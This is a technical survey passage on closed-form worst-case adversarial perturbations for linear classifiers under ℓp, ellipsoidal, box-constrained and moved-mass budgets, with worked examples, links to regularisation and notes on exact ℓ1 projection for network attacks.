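# Closed-form worst-case adversarial perturbations under non-Euclidean budgets

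## The worst-case problem and what counts as a valid solution

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning classifier's input, small by some stated measure, that an adversary chooses to make the classifier's answer worse. For example, Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, show a photograph that a model labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After faint noise, scaled by 0.005, is added, the model labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. To study such changes mathematically, researchers fix a budget, which is the largest distance the adversary may move an input. They then look for the worst-case point, the point within the budget where the classifier's loss, a numerical measure of its error, is highest.

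Attackers usually search for the worst-case point step by step when the target is a deep network. Linear classifiers are much simpler, so the point often has a closed form, an explicit formula that needs no iterative search. The formula is easy for ordinary straight-line distance. Other distances take more care, because a formula can return a point the adversary isn't allowed to use.

Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, note that linear models are useful in their own right in genetics, where features far outnumber observations and practitioners often prefer simple, heavily regularised models. Linear formulas are also used in attacks on networks. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, explains that DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation at each step and applies the linear formula to that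 approximation.

### The classifier, the loss and the adversary

A binary linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, for instance pixel brightnesses. The classifier has d weights w and an offset b, and it computes a score:

score(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The linear classifier outputs +1 if the score w·x + b is positive and −1 otherwise. The points with score zero form the decision boundary. For an input with true label y, the signed score y(w·x + b) is positive when the input lies on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the input moves farther from the boundary on that side.

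The margin of a classifier is the smallest distance from a correctly classified training point to the decision boundary. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) equivalently describes it as the size of the smallest perturbation that causes the classifier to misclassify one of these points. An adversary with a budget below the margin therefore cannot change any correct classification on the training data to an incorrect one.

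Training needs something less abrupt than right or wrong, so it uses a loss h that never rises as the signed score s rises. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) lists three common choices: the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)), the exponential loss e^(−s) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s). Ordinary training looks for the w and b with the lowest average loss on the training inputs as they stand. Adversarial training first lets the adversary move every input. With d(x, x′) for the distance between two points and ε for the budget, the problem is:

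minimise over (w, b) the average over i of [ max of h(y_i(w·x′ + b)) over all x′ with d(x_i, x′) ≤ ε ]

The bracketed quantity is the robust loss of training point i. The inner maximisation is the problem of finding the x′ that attains this loss for the current w and b.

Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, describe how the two levels fit together. Each iteration computes the worst-case perturbation for every training point at the current weights, averages the gradients of the loss at the perturbed points, and updates the weights with one gradient descent step. The inner problem must therefore be solved once per training point per iteration, which is a practical reason to want a formula for its solution.

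For a linear classifier the choice of loss hardly matters to the adversary. While the adversary moves, w and b stay fixed, and the loss depends on x′ only through the signed score. Suppose x′ has the lowest signed score of all the points within the budget. Every other allowed point has a signed score at least as high, so its loss is no higher. That makes x′ a worst-case point, and the argument used nothing about h except that it never rises. The adversary's task comes down to this:

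minimise y(w·x′ + b) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Maurya and colleagues state the worst-case perturbation for the logistic loss and the hinge loss in separate theorems, each for an arbitrary norm, and the two theorems give the same perturbation. Ribeiro and colleagues write the robust loss under a norm budget as h evaluated at the signed score minus ε times the dual norm of w. The dual norm of w is the most that a perturbation of norm 1 can change the score.

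If a loss has flat stretches, the worst-case point may not be unique. The hinge loss, for example, is zero for every signed score of 1 or more, so for an input deep inside its own class, all the allowed points may have the same loss, zero. Every allowed point is then a worst-case point, including the one with the lowest signed score.

The reduction does not require a linear classifier. Maurya and colleagues also apply it to a two-layer neural network with two classes, but they then have to minimise a nonlinear function, for which they use an iterative method. When the classifier is linear, the remaining problem is simple enough to solve with a formula.

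### Distances other than the straight line

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) defines distance-based attacks in general terms. The adversary may replace x with any x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d can be any metric. Under a metric, the distance between two points is zero exactly when they are the same point, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Here, "non-Euclidean" refers to any metric other than Euclidean distance, which is broader than its use in geometry, where the word usually implies curvature.

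The mildest departure from a Euclidean budget is to use another norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures a perturbation by its largest change to any coordinate. If the adversary brightens every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm and 10 in the Euclidean norm.

Moved mass treats an image's brightness as piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, between two images is the least total work needed to rearrange the sand in one to match the other, where moving sand farther takes more work. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) introduced this distance as a budget for attacks on images. In the paper's units, a budget of 0.1 lets the adversary move 10% of the brightness by one pixel. The inputs must be non-negative and sum to 1, so that both images hold the same amount of sand.

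On a curved space, distance is the length of the shortest route that stays in the space. On a globe, for example, the straight line between two cities runs underground, so an adversary confined to the surface cannot add an arbitrary vector to the input. Weber, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space*, work in hyperbolic space, which curves the opposite way from a globe and suits tree-like data, and they write α for the budget there.

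Some attacks fit no metric. Dohmatob gives the erasure of pixels as an example.

The choice of distance determines which inputs count as safe. Wong and colleagues illustrate this with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right is a small change when measured by moved mass, because all the brightness travels a short way, but it is a maximal change in the ℓ∞ norm. Turning every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in the ℓ∞ norm but a large one in moved mass, because brightness has to travel halfway across the image.

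In a slightly larger example, labels change under one distance and hold under the other. The input is a strip of ten pixels whose brightnesses are non-negative and sum to 1. The classifier's score is the total brightness of the left five pixels minus that of the right five. The adversary has either an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 or a moved-mass budget of 0.6, where moving all the brightness by one pixel counts as 1.

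- An image with 0.2 in each of the left five pixels has score 1. Under the ℓ∞ budget the adversary can dim each of these to 0.05 and raise each of the others to 0.15, which brings the score to −0.5 and changes the label. Under the moved-mass budget half the brightness would have to cross the middle. The cheapest way to do that costs 0.9, so the label is safe.
- An image with all its brightness in the fifth pixel also has score 1. The ℓ∞ adversary can take only 0.15 away from the one bright pixel, and the score stays at 0.7 or above. The moved-mass adversary carries 0.6 across the middle to the sixth pixel, and the score drops to −0.2.

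Neither budget is always the stricter one. Similarly, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the most robust linear classifier for a dataset only relative to a norm.

On real images, robustness under one distance can carry over to another, though nothing guarantees it. Wong and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and cut its accuracy from 94.7% to 3% with a moved-mass budget of 0.1. The same attack lowered the accuracy of a model with certified training against ℓ∞ perturbations only from 66% to 61%, but that model was much less accurate than the ordinary one before any attack. Mądry and Kolter call the choice of allowed perturbations "an important question (that we put aside)".

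### Three questions about one input

For a given classifier, input and budget, one can ask whether a worst-case point exists, whether a label-changing point exists (a point within the budget that the classifier assigns to a different class from the original input), and whether there is a formula for either. Authors often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ even for one-dimensional inputs.

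If the score of a number x is x itself, the boundary is at 0. An input at 2 with true label +1 is then at distance 2 from the boundary, and its logistic loss before any attack is 0.13.

| | Budget 1 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed points | 1 to 3 | −1 to 5 |
| Worst-case point | 1 | −1 |
| Logistic loss there | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Label-changing points | none | −1 to 0 |

A worst-case point exists under both budgets. With budget 1, it raises the loss but does not change the label. With budget 3, every point in an interval changes the label, but only one of them is the worst-case point.

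A worst-case point does not always exist either. Suppose the loss rises with distance and the budget required a distance strictly below 1. The adversary could move 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 but never 1, so no allowed point would have the highest loss. The definition of the budget therefore uses "at most".

As for formulas, the worst-case point here is 2 − ε whatever the budget. There is a second formula, for the smallest move that reaches the boundary, and it gives 0 without looking at the budget at all. Chan keeps the two problems apart as the max-loss attack and the min-distance attack. Ribeiro and colleagues draw a similar line and note that adversarial training builds on the first. The second formula still settles whether a label-changing point exists, once one compares the distance it finds with the budget. (If the two are exactly equal, the answer hangs on how the classifier treats a score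 of zero.)

With two classes and a linear classifier, the allowed point with the lowest signed score solves the inner maximisation and also determines whether any allowed point changes the label, so the two questions are easily confused. If that point keeps its label, so does every other allowed point. But the inner maximisation still has a solution when no allowed point changes the label. Weber and colleagues define the robust loss as a maximum over all points within the budget, then restrict themselves to adversarial examples that change the label, so some inputs may contribute none in a given round of training. By their own definition, such an input still has a worst-case point, as the input at 2 does with budget 1.

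With three or more classes, the allowed point that maximises the loss may leave the label unchanged even when another allowed point changes it. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows this for the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. In a ten-class example of this construction, the correct class gets probability 0.11 at one allowed point, one rival gets 0.09 and the others get 0.10 each, so the label is right and the loss is 2.21. At another allowed point, the correct class gets 0.49 and a single rival gets 0.51, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An adversary who maximises the loss picks the first point and misses the label change. Robey and colleagues propose to maximise, for each wrong class in turn, its score minus the score of the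 correct class. If the largest value over all wrong classes and allowed points is positive, the point that attains it changes the label. Otherwise, no label-changing point exists. For two classes and a linear classifier, this is the same as minimising the signed score.

### Invalid and inexact solutions

A formula or solver can fail in two ways, with quite different consequences. One is to return an invalid solution, which is an output that is undefined, over budget or outside the set of possible inputs. On the line, the smallest-move formula returns 0 for the input at 2, which is invalid under a budget of 1 because it lies at distance 2. Its logistic loss is 0.69, more than twice the true robust loss of 0.31, so anyone training on it would be defending against a stronger adversary than they had specified. Other invalid outputs err in other directions, and an undefined one gives no loss to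 train on. Robey and colleagues guard against invalid outputs in their image attack by projecting every step back onto the points that are within the budget and have all pixel values between 0 and 1.

An inexact solution is a valid point with a lower loss than the worst-case point. For example, with budget 1, a search on the line that stopped at 1.5 would find a loss of 0.20, while the worst-case loss is 0.31. Because the loss at any valid point is at most the robust loss, an inexact solution can only make the classifier look more robust than it is.

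Approximate methods may not find the worst case, by design. Wong and colleagues found that exact projection onto the moved-mass budget took too much computation to repeat at every step of an attack, so they solve a smoothed version of the problem. They point out that its solutions still lie within the true budget, which keeps the attack valid, though it may fall short of the worst case. That may be enough for an adversary who only wants a wrong answer, since, as Chan tells his students, a less than optimal attack can still fool the classifier. Adversarial training needs more than a wrong answer because its objective is the robust loss itself.

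Invalid outputs are usually easier to catch than inexact ones. Checking validity takes one distance computation and a check that the point is a possible input, whereas detecting inexactness requires knowing the robust loss, or at least an upper bound on it.

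## Formulas for linear classifiers under norm budgets

Under a norm budget, the adversary adds a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε to the input x. The signed score becomes y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ). The adversary controls only the second term, so the inner maximisation reduces to minimising y(w·δ).

### How far the score can fall

The dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest w·δ for a perturbation of norm 1, so the largest value within the budget is ε‖w‖*. A norm gives δ and −δ the same length, so the smallest value is −ε‖w‖*. For either label, then:

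lowest signed score within the budget = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*

*Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Dohmatob, 2024) derives the worst-case drop in signed score in two lines for an arbitrary norm. Some δ attains the drop exactly, because the perturbations of norm at most ε form a closed and bounded set, and a linear function reaches its extremes on such a set. The drop doesn't depend on x, and the same δ attains it for every input with the same true label.

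### Distance to the boundary

One can also ask how short δ can be if it has to bring the score to zero. Such a δ satisfies w·δ = −(w·x + b). The definition of the dual norm implies |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖*‖δ‖, which Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, calls the generalised Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. So ‖δ‖ is at least |w·x + b|/‖w‖*, and the worst-case direction, scaled to that length, reaches the boundary. Hence:

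distance from x to the boundary = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*

The general formula predates research on adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997; journal version 1999), Mangasarian found a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm. He was looking for the plane that separates two sets of points with the smallest total distance from the misclassified points to the plane, whereas earlier methods had minimised stand-ins for that distance.

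Even with a formula for the distance, the best plane was still hard to find. Mangasarian restated his problem as minimising a convex function over the weights w with dual norm ‖w‖* = 1. If the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) measures distance, these weights form the surface of a d-dimensional cube, which has 2d faces, and solving one linear program per face solves the problem. He showed that a related decision problem is NP-complete for every other ℓp norm, so no efficient general method is known for those norms.

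Comparing the input's distance to the decision boundary with ε shows whether a perturbation within the budget can change the label. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) proves that no such perturbation exists when the distance exceeds ε for the linear approximation of any differentiable classifier, with the gradient in place of w. For a network, the result is only as reliable as the linear approximation.

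Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, use the criterion to calculate the probability that an input has a label-changing point within the budget. Under a Euclidean budget ε, a correctly classified positive input has such a point when its score lies between 0 and ε‖w‖₂. These inputs fill a strip of width ε along the boundary. For Gaussian data the score is also Gaussian, so the normal distribution gives the share of inputs in the strip.

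### The worst-case perturbation for each norm

The table gives the δ that maximises w·δ, for w ≠ 0. The adversary uses this δ against inputs with true label −1 and its negative against inputs with true label +1.

| Budget | Dual norm of w | Maximising δ | Unique when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest absolute weight | ε times the sign of the largest weight, in that coordinate only | no other weight is equally large in absolute value |
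| ℓ2 | ‖w‖₂ | εw/‖w‖₂ | always |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ | ε times the sign of the weight, in every coordinate | no weight is zero |
| Ellipsoid δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε² | √(wᵀΣw) | εΣw/√(wᵀΣw) | always |

For the ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity, the dual norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Balda and colleagues give the solution, which is always unique:

δ_i = ε sign(w_i) |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1), where q = p/(p − 1)

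With p = 2, the formula gives the Euclidean row of the table. As p grows, q approaches 1, the power q − 1 approaches zero, and all coordinates with non-zero weights move by nearly the same amount. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit, and the changes to all coordinates except the one with the largest weight shrink to zero. At p = 1, q is undefined, so code that plugs in p = 1 returns an invalid solution, although the ℓ1 row gives a valid one. The formula also divides by zero when w = 0. No perturbation changes the score in that case, so every allowed perturbation is a worst case.

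Several perturbations can tie for the worst case because the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls have corners and flat faces. With w = (3, −3, 2) and an ℓ1 budget, the adversary can put the whole perturbation on the first feature or the second, or divide it between them. With w = (3, 0, 2) and an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can change the second feature by any amount between −ε and ε. Tied perturbations all give the same loss, so the choice among them doesn't affect the robust loss, but it does affect which perturbed inputs are used in training.

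The ellipsoid, defined by a symmetric positive definite matrix Σ, suits features on different scales. If Σ is diagonal with entries s_i², the adversary can move feature i alone by up to ε s_i. Substituting δ = Σ^(1/2)u turns the budget into ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε and the objective into (Σ^(1/2)w)·u. The Euclidean formula solves that problem, and transforming back gives the last row. When Σ has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the worst case may move a feature whose weight is zero, because moving it along with a correlated feature uses less of the budget than moving that feature alone. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) interpret the common practice of rescaling all features to about the same variance before training as an assumption that the disturbances are ellipsoidal in the original units.

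Shi and Ding solve a less standard case, in which movement along the signal direction, the line between the two class means, is limited to some τ in addition to the Euclidean budget ε. They add this limit because a perturbation along that line may actually turn a member of one class into a member of the other. The allowed set is a ball with two opposite caps sliced off. It is still convex and symmetric, so it is the ball of some norm, and the dual-norm formula holds. If θ is the angle between w and the signal direction, the worst-case perturbation moves by the smaller of ε cos θ and τ along the signal direction and uses the rest of the Euclidean budget at right angles to it.

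The expression for the direction orthogonal to the signal becomes 0/0 when w points exactly along the signal. A worst-case point still exists in this case. The adversary moves by τ along the signal, and any remaining orthogonal movement does not change the score.

### A worked example

The example classifier has w = (3, −1, 2) and b = 0, and the input x = (1, 1, 0.5) has true label +1. The score is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, and the logistic loss is 0.05. The ellipsoid in the last row has Σ = diag(1, 1, 4), so the third feature can move twice as far as the others.

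| Budget | ‖w‖* | Distance to boundary | Nearest boundary point | Score after worst case, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 6 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | −0.6 |
| ℓ2 | 3.74 | 0.80 | (0.36, 1.21, 0.07) | 0.76 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1.2 |
| Ellipsoid | 5.10 | 0.59 | (0.65, 1.12, −0.42) | −0.06 |

With a budget of 0.6, the label changes under the ℓ∞ norm and the ellipsoid but stays the same under the other two. The ℓ∞ adversary moves each of the three features by 0.6, while the ℓ1 adversary has 0.6 in total and puts it all into the first feature, which has the largest weight. The robust logistic loss is 1.04 under the ℓ∞ budget and 0.26 under the ℓ1 budget.

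Using the formula for the wrong norm produces both kinds of error from the previous section. If the budget is ℓ∞ but someone scales the Euclidean direction until its largest coordinate has magnitude 0.6, the perturbation is (−0.6, 0.2, −0.4). This solution is inexact because it lowers the score by 2.8 instead of 3.6, which leaves the score at 0.2 and misses an available label change. If the budget is Euclidean but someone uses the ℓ∞ formula, all three features move by 0.6. This solution is invalid because its Euclidean length is 1.04, which exceeds the budget.

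### Budgets with no worst case

Xu and colleagues allow perturbation sets more general than norm balls, but require the supremum of w·δ to be finite for every w. They note that if the set isn't closed, there may be no δ that attains the supremum. As with a strict budget, including the set's boundary fixes this. An infinite supremum is a more serious problem, and it arises when the adversary can move the input arbitrarily far in a direction that changes the score.

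A seminorm behaves like a norm except that it may assign length zero to a nonzero perturbation. Suppose that in the worked example the budget limits only the larger of the changes to the first two features. The adversary can then lower the third feature, which has weight 2, by any amount without using the budget, and each unit takes 2 off the score. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses therefore grow without limit, so there is no worst-case point under any budget, even a budget of zero. Many points still change the label, since lowering the third feature by more than 1.5 is enough.

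A bounded loss does not guarantee that a worst-case point exists. The loss 1/(1 + e^s), for a signed score s, approaches 1 but never reaches it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a worst-case point does exist, because any point that changes the label attains the maximum loss.

If w gives the unmeasured third feature a weight of zero, the difficulty disappears, and the dual-norm formula applies to the remaining features. A learner who trains with an unbounded loss against this adversary therefore has to ignore the third feature, however informative it is.

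Counting the changed features has the same problem. The count is a metric, so being a metric does not guarantee that a worst case exists. If the adversary may change one feature by any amount, lowering the first feature of the example by 1,000 lowers the score by 3,000. Only w = 0 then has a finite robust loss, and that classifier ignores its input. Balda and colleagues mention published attacks that change one pixel or a few. Pixel values are bounded, and such bounds restore a worst case.

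### The link to regularisation

In the robust loss h( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖* ), the term ε‖w‖* is inside the loss function h. Regularisation also penalises large weights, so that the classifier fits less of the noise, but it adds the penalty outside the loss function. The difference matters for inputs far from the boundary. The input in the worked example has a signed score of 3 and a hinge loss of zero. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the score to 2.4, which leaves the hinge loss at zero, whereas a penalty outside the loss would have added 0.6. For the hinge loss, the outside penalty equals the adversary's effect when the signed score is at most 1, and overstates it otherwise.

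Xu and colleagues prove an exact equivalence for the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss plus a norm penalty. They consider a different adversary, which has a single budget c to share among all the training points, so the lengths of the perturbations add up to at most c. If no linear classifier gets every training point right, the worst-case total hinge loss is the ordinary total plus c‖w‖*.

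Their proof bounds the worst-case total loss from below and above. For the lower bound, the assumption about the data guarantees that some training point is always misclassified. The hinge loss of that point rises as its signed score falls, so an adversary who uses the whole budget on it raises the total loss by c‖w‖*. Spreading the budget across points cannot raise the total more, because a unit of budget raises the loss of any point by at most ‖w‖*. If the classifier instead gets every point right with margin to spare, part of the budget lowers scores without raising the loss, and the penalty is only an upper bound.

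Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic because m points with a budget of c each could move by mc in total. This objection is reasonable if the perturbations represent noise in the training data. But an attacker who perturbs inputs one at a time has the full budget for each, so the theorem does not imply that an ordinary SVM solves adversarial training as defined here.

In linear regression, squared error rises on both sides of the target, so the adversary pushes the prediction farther away on whichever side it already lies. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that the worst-case squared error is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)². This expands to the ordinary squared error plus a norm penalty, ε²‖w‖*², and a cross term, 2ε‖w‖*|y − w·x|, which depends on the data.

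The cross term reduces to a plain penalty if the targets are non-negative, every feature averages zero over the training set, and w is small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. The average gap between target and prediction then equals the average target for any such w. As a result, the solution for an ℓ∞ budget is also a solution of the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on ‖w‖₁. Similar reasoning connects the ℓ2 budget with ridge regression, which penalizes ‖w‖₂². On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, Ribeiro and colleagues found the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso.

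When there are more features than observations, ridge regression and the lasso approach an exact fit to the training data only as their penalty shrinks to zero. But adversarial training produces the exact fit with the smallest dual norm for every budget up to a positive threshold, then abruptly stops doing so. For example, let x be a single observation with Euclidean length 1 and target 1, and let the weights be a times x. With budget ε, the square root of the robust loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. This is minimized at a = 1, an exact fit, when ε < 1, and at a = 0 when ε > 1.

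Ribeiro and colleagues can set the ℓ∞ budget for their bound on prediction error without knowing how noisy the targets are, whereas the corresponding lasso bound needs a penalty that scales with the noise.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, study the best robust weights when the data distribution is known. They assume Gaussian features with covariance Σ and targets that follow true weights w₀ plus noise. The w that minimises (w − w₀)ᵀΣ(w − w₀) + ε²‖w‖*² achieves the lowest possible robust error up to a constant factor. It is a regularised version of w₀, with the squared budget ε² as the penalty strength. For an ellipsoidal budget δᵀBδ ≤ ε², the minimiser has the closed form (Σ + ε²B⁻¹)⁻¹Σw₀.

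Classification has no such general result. With w scaled so that ‖w‖* = 1, an input counts as a robust error when its signed score is at most ε. Dohmatob, citing earlier work, points out that no convex loss is consistent for this error count when ε is positive, so minimising the loss on ever more data need not lead to the linear classifier with the fewest robust errors. He concludes that regularisation heuristics also have no general robustness guarantee. Separable data are an exception.

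### When the best classifier changes with the budget

One might hope that the best ordinary classifier is also the best robust one, only with a higher error. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out when this is true for two equally likely Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a common covariance Σ. They prove that a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers here, with or without an adversary. The score of an input from the positive class has mean w·μ and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), and the adversary subtracts ε‖w‖*. If Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, then with b = 0:

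robust error = Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / √(wᵀΣw) )

Suppose the budget is the ellipsoid built from the data's own covariance. Then ‖w‖* is √(wᵀΣw), the same quantity as the denominator, and the fraction is its value without an adversary minus ε. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which w is best, so one classifier is optimal for every budget. (The paper prints the adversary's optimal shift in this case as the budget times μ. That has the right length only if μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = 1, and otherwise one has to divide by √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ).)

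With any other norm, the best w can depend on ε. Bhagoji and colleagues solve for the optimal weights when the adversary is ℓ∞ and Σ is the identity matrix. For non-negative means, the adversary shifts each feature by the smaller of μ_i and ε, which pulls the two classes together. The optimal weights are proportional to the remaining means, max(μ_i − ε, 0), so every feature with a mean of at most ε gets zero weight.

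Suppose one feature has mean 2 and a hundred others have mean 0.2 each. Without an adversary, the best weights are proportional to the means, and the weak features together contribute as much as the strong one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, an adversary can reduce the mean of every weak feature to zero, so the best robust classifier uses only the strong one.

| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under ℓ∞ budget 0.2 |
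|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to the means | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Strong feature only | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Neither classifier is best in both columns. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this trade-off to a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the geometry of the data, because the weak features help classification but are small enough for the ℓ∞ adversary to cancel. Against a Euclidean adversary, whose norm matches the geometry of these data, weights proportional to the means remain optimal for every budget.

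## Formulas for bounded inputs and for moved mass

In the norm formulas, only the budget limits how far the adversary can move a feature. But when image brightness is scaled to [0, 1], the adversary must also stay inside the box, the set of inputs whose features all lie in [0, 1].

The input of the worked example, x = (1, 1, 0.5) with w = (3, −1, 2) and score 3, lies in the box. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the formula gives a score of −0.6 at the point (0.4, 1.6, −0.1), but 1.6 and −0.1 are outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. The usual fix is clipping, which replaces every value above 1 with 1 and every value below 0 with 0. The clipped point (0.4, 1, 0) has a score of 0.2, so the label does not change.

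### When clipping is exact

Clipping never moves a feature farther from its original value, because the original value already lies in [0, 1]. The clipped point therefore stays within any ℓp budget and is always valid, but it may not be the exact worst case.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each feature can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. Feature i can take any value between max(0, x_i − ε) and min(1, x_i + ε). The score is a sum with one term per feature, so the adversary picks the worse end of each interval. Clipping the formula's output to [0, 1] gives exactly that end.

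Under an ℓ1 budget, the total change across all features is limited. With ε = 1.5, the formula uses the whole budget on the first feature and gives a score of −1.5 at (−0.5, 1, 0.5). Clipping raises both the first feature and the score to 0. This leaves 0.5 of the budget unused, which the adversary could have used to lower the third feature to 0. The true worst case is (0, 1, 0), with score −1.

| Budget | Score from the formula | Score after clipping | True worst case |
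|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| ℓ1, ε = 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 |

Clipping is also inexact for the Euclidean budget, because the features again share a single budget. The exact solution moves each feature by t|w_i| in the harmful direction, stops it at the edge of the box, and raises t until the whole perturbation has length ε. In the example, the second feature is already at 1 and can't rise, so the first and third features use the whole budget.

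The box can also change the distance to the decision boundary. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the example's nearest boundary point, (0.5, 1.5, 0), is at distance 0.5 but outside the box, and the nearest one inside is at distance 0.67. Under the ℓ1 norm the distance is still 1, because the nearest boundary point, (0, 1, 0.5), is already in the box. For some classifiers, no budget is large enough to change the label. The lowest score in the box is −1, so if the offset b were 2 instead of 0, every allowed input would have a positive score, and even the worst-case point would keep the original label.

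### The exact ℓ1 solution

For the ℓ1 budget, a greedy procedure gives the exact answer:

1. For each feature, find its room, which is how far it can move in the harmful direction before it leaves the box.
2. Sort the features by |w_i|, largest first.
3. Move each feature in turn by its full room, until the budget runs out partway through one of them.

Each unit of budget used on feature i changes the score by |w_i|, so the optimal attack always moves the feature with the largest |w_i| that still has room. In the example, the features have room to move by 1, 0 and 0.5, so a budget of 1.5 uses all the room and a larger budget would add nothing.

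Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove that this procedure is optimal. Their proposition sorts the weights in increasing order, but their proof correctly sorts them in decreasing order. Code that follows the proposition can return an inexact solution. With a budget of 1, it would lower the third feature before the first and reach a score of 0.5, when the worst case is 0.

If the budget limits the number of changed features instead of the sum of the changes, the adversary ranks features by the product of |w_i| and room and changes the top ones, because the size of each change doesn't count against the budget. With one change allowed, the example's worst score is 0.

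### Projection and steepest descent for networks

Croce and Hein needed the exact solution for attacks on image classifiers. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack on networks, repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss, then projects the result, replacing it with the nearest allowed point in Euclidean distance. The steepest-descent step solves the linear problem with the loss gradient in place of the weights.

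The box matters most for ℓ1 because the usual ℓ1 budgets are large. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use a budget of 12, against standard budgets of 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. The formula without the box would put all 12 units on a single value that can change by at most 1. For an input with 3,024 values drawn uniformly at random, they calculate that the exact step changes 24.7 values on average. This is slightly more than twice the budget because each value can move by one half on average before it reaches the edge of the box. SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 attack, already changed many values per step for speed, and this calculation partly justifies doing so. But SLIDE fixes the number of values in advance, whereas the best number depends on the input and the gradient. Croce and Hein's attack starts by changing a fifth of all values, then adapts the number to the best point found so far.

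Their projection has nearly a closed form. Let u be the point after the step, and let room_i be the distance from x_i to the edge of the box in the direction of u_i. The projected point moves feature i away from x_i, towards u_i, by:

max(0, min(|u_i − x_i| − λ, room_i))

If the changes at λ = 0 add up to at most ε, then λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value at which they add up to exactly ε. To find it, it is enough to sort the values of λ at which some feature starts or stops moving, so the time grows only as d log d, as it does for the ℓ1 ball without a box.

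Earlier attacks projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped. Suppose the budget is 1.2 and a step moves the example from x to (−1, 1, −0.5), lowering the first feature by 2 and the third by 1.

| Method | Fall in features 1 and 3 | Budget used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project onto the ball, then clip | 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Clip, then project onto the ball | 0.85 and 0.35 | 1.2 | −0.25 |
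| Exact projection (λ = 0.8) | 1 and 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

All three points are valid, but only the exact projection reaches the worst case here. Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never gives a point farther from x in ℓ1 distance than the exact projection does, and under mild conditions gives a strictly closer one. An attack that projects and then clips therefore has trouble reaching part of the allowed set. In their simulations, the shortfall in distance was largest after steps that changed fewer than 50 values, and SLIDE's steps change about 31. Using the exact projection in SLIDE and other ℓ1 attacks on two CIFAR-10 networks raised the networks' loss and lowered their accuracy in almost every case.

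A box limits each feature separately. Clipping alone is not enough for constraints that link several features, such as the requirement that the total stay fixed when a perturbation moves mass.

### The linear adversary under a moved-mass budget

A transport plan Π records how an adversary rearranges an image. Its entry Π_ij is the amount of brightness that goes from pixel i to pixel j, and Π_ii is the amount that stays. Pixel i has x_i to give, so Σ_j Π_ij = x_i. The new image z collects what arrives: z_j = Σ_i Π_ij. Moving one unit from i to j costs c_ij, with c_ii = 0. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan from x to z. (Some researchers also use this distance as a budget for shifting a whole data distribution, which is a different problem.)

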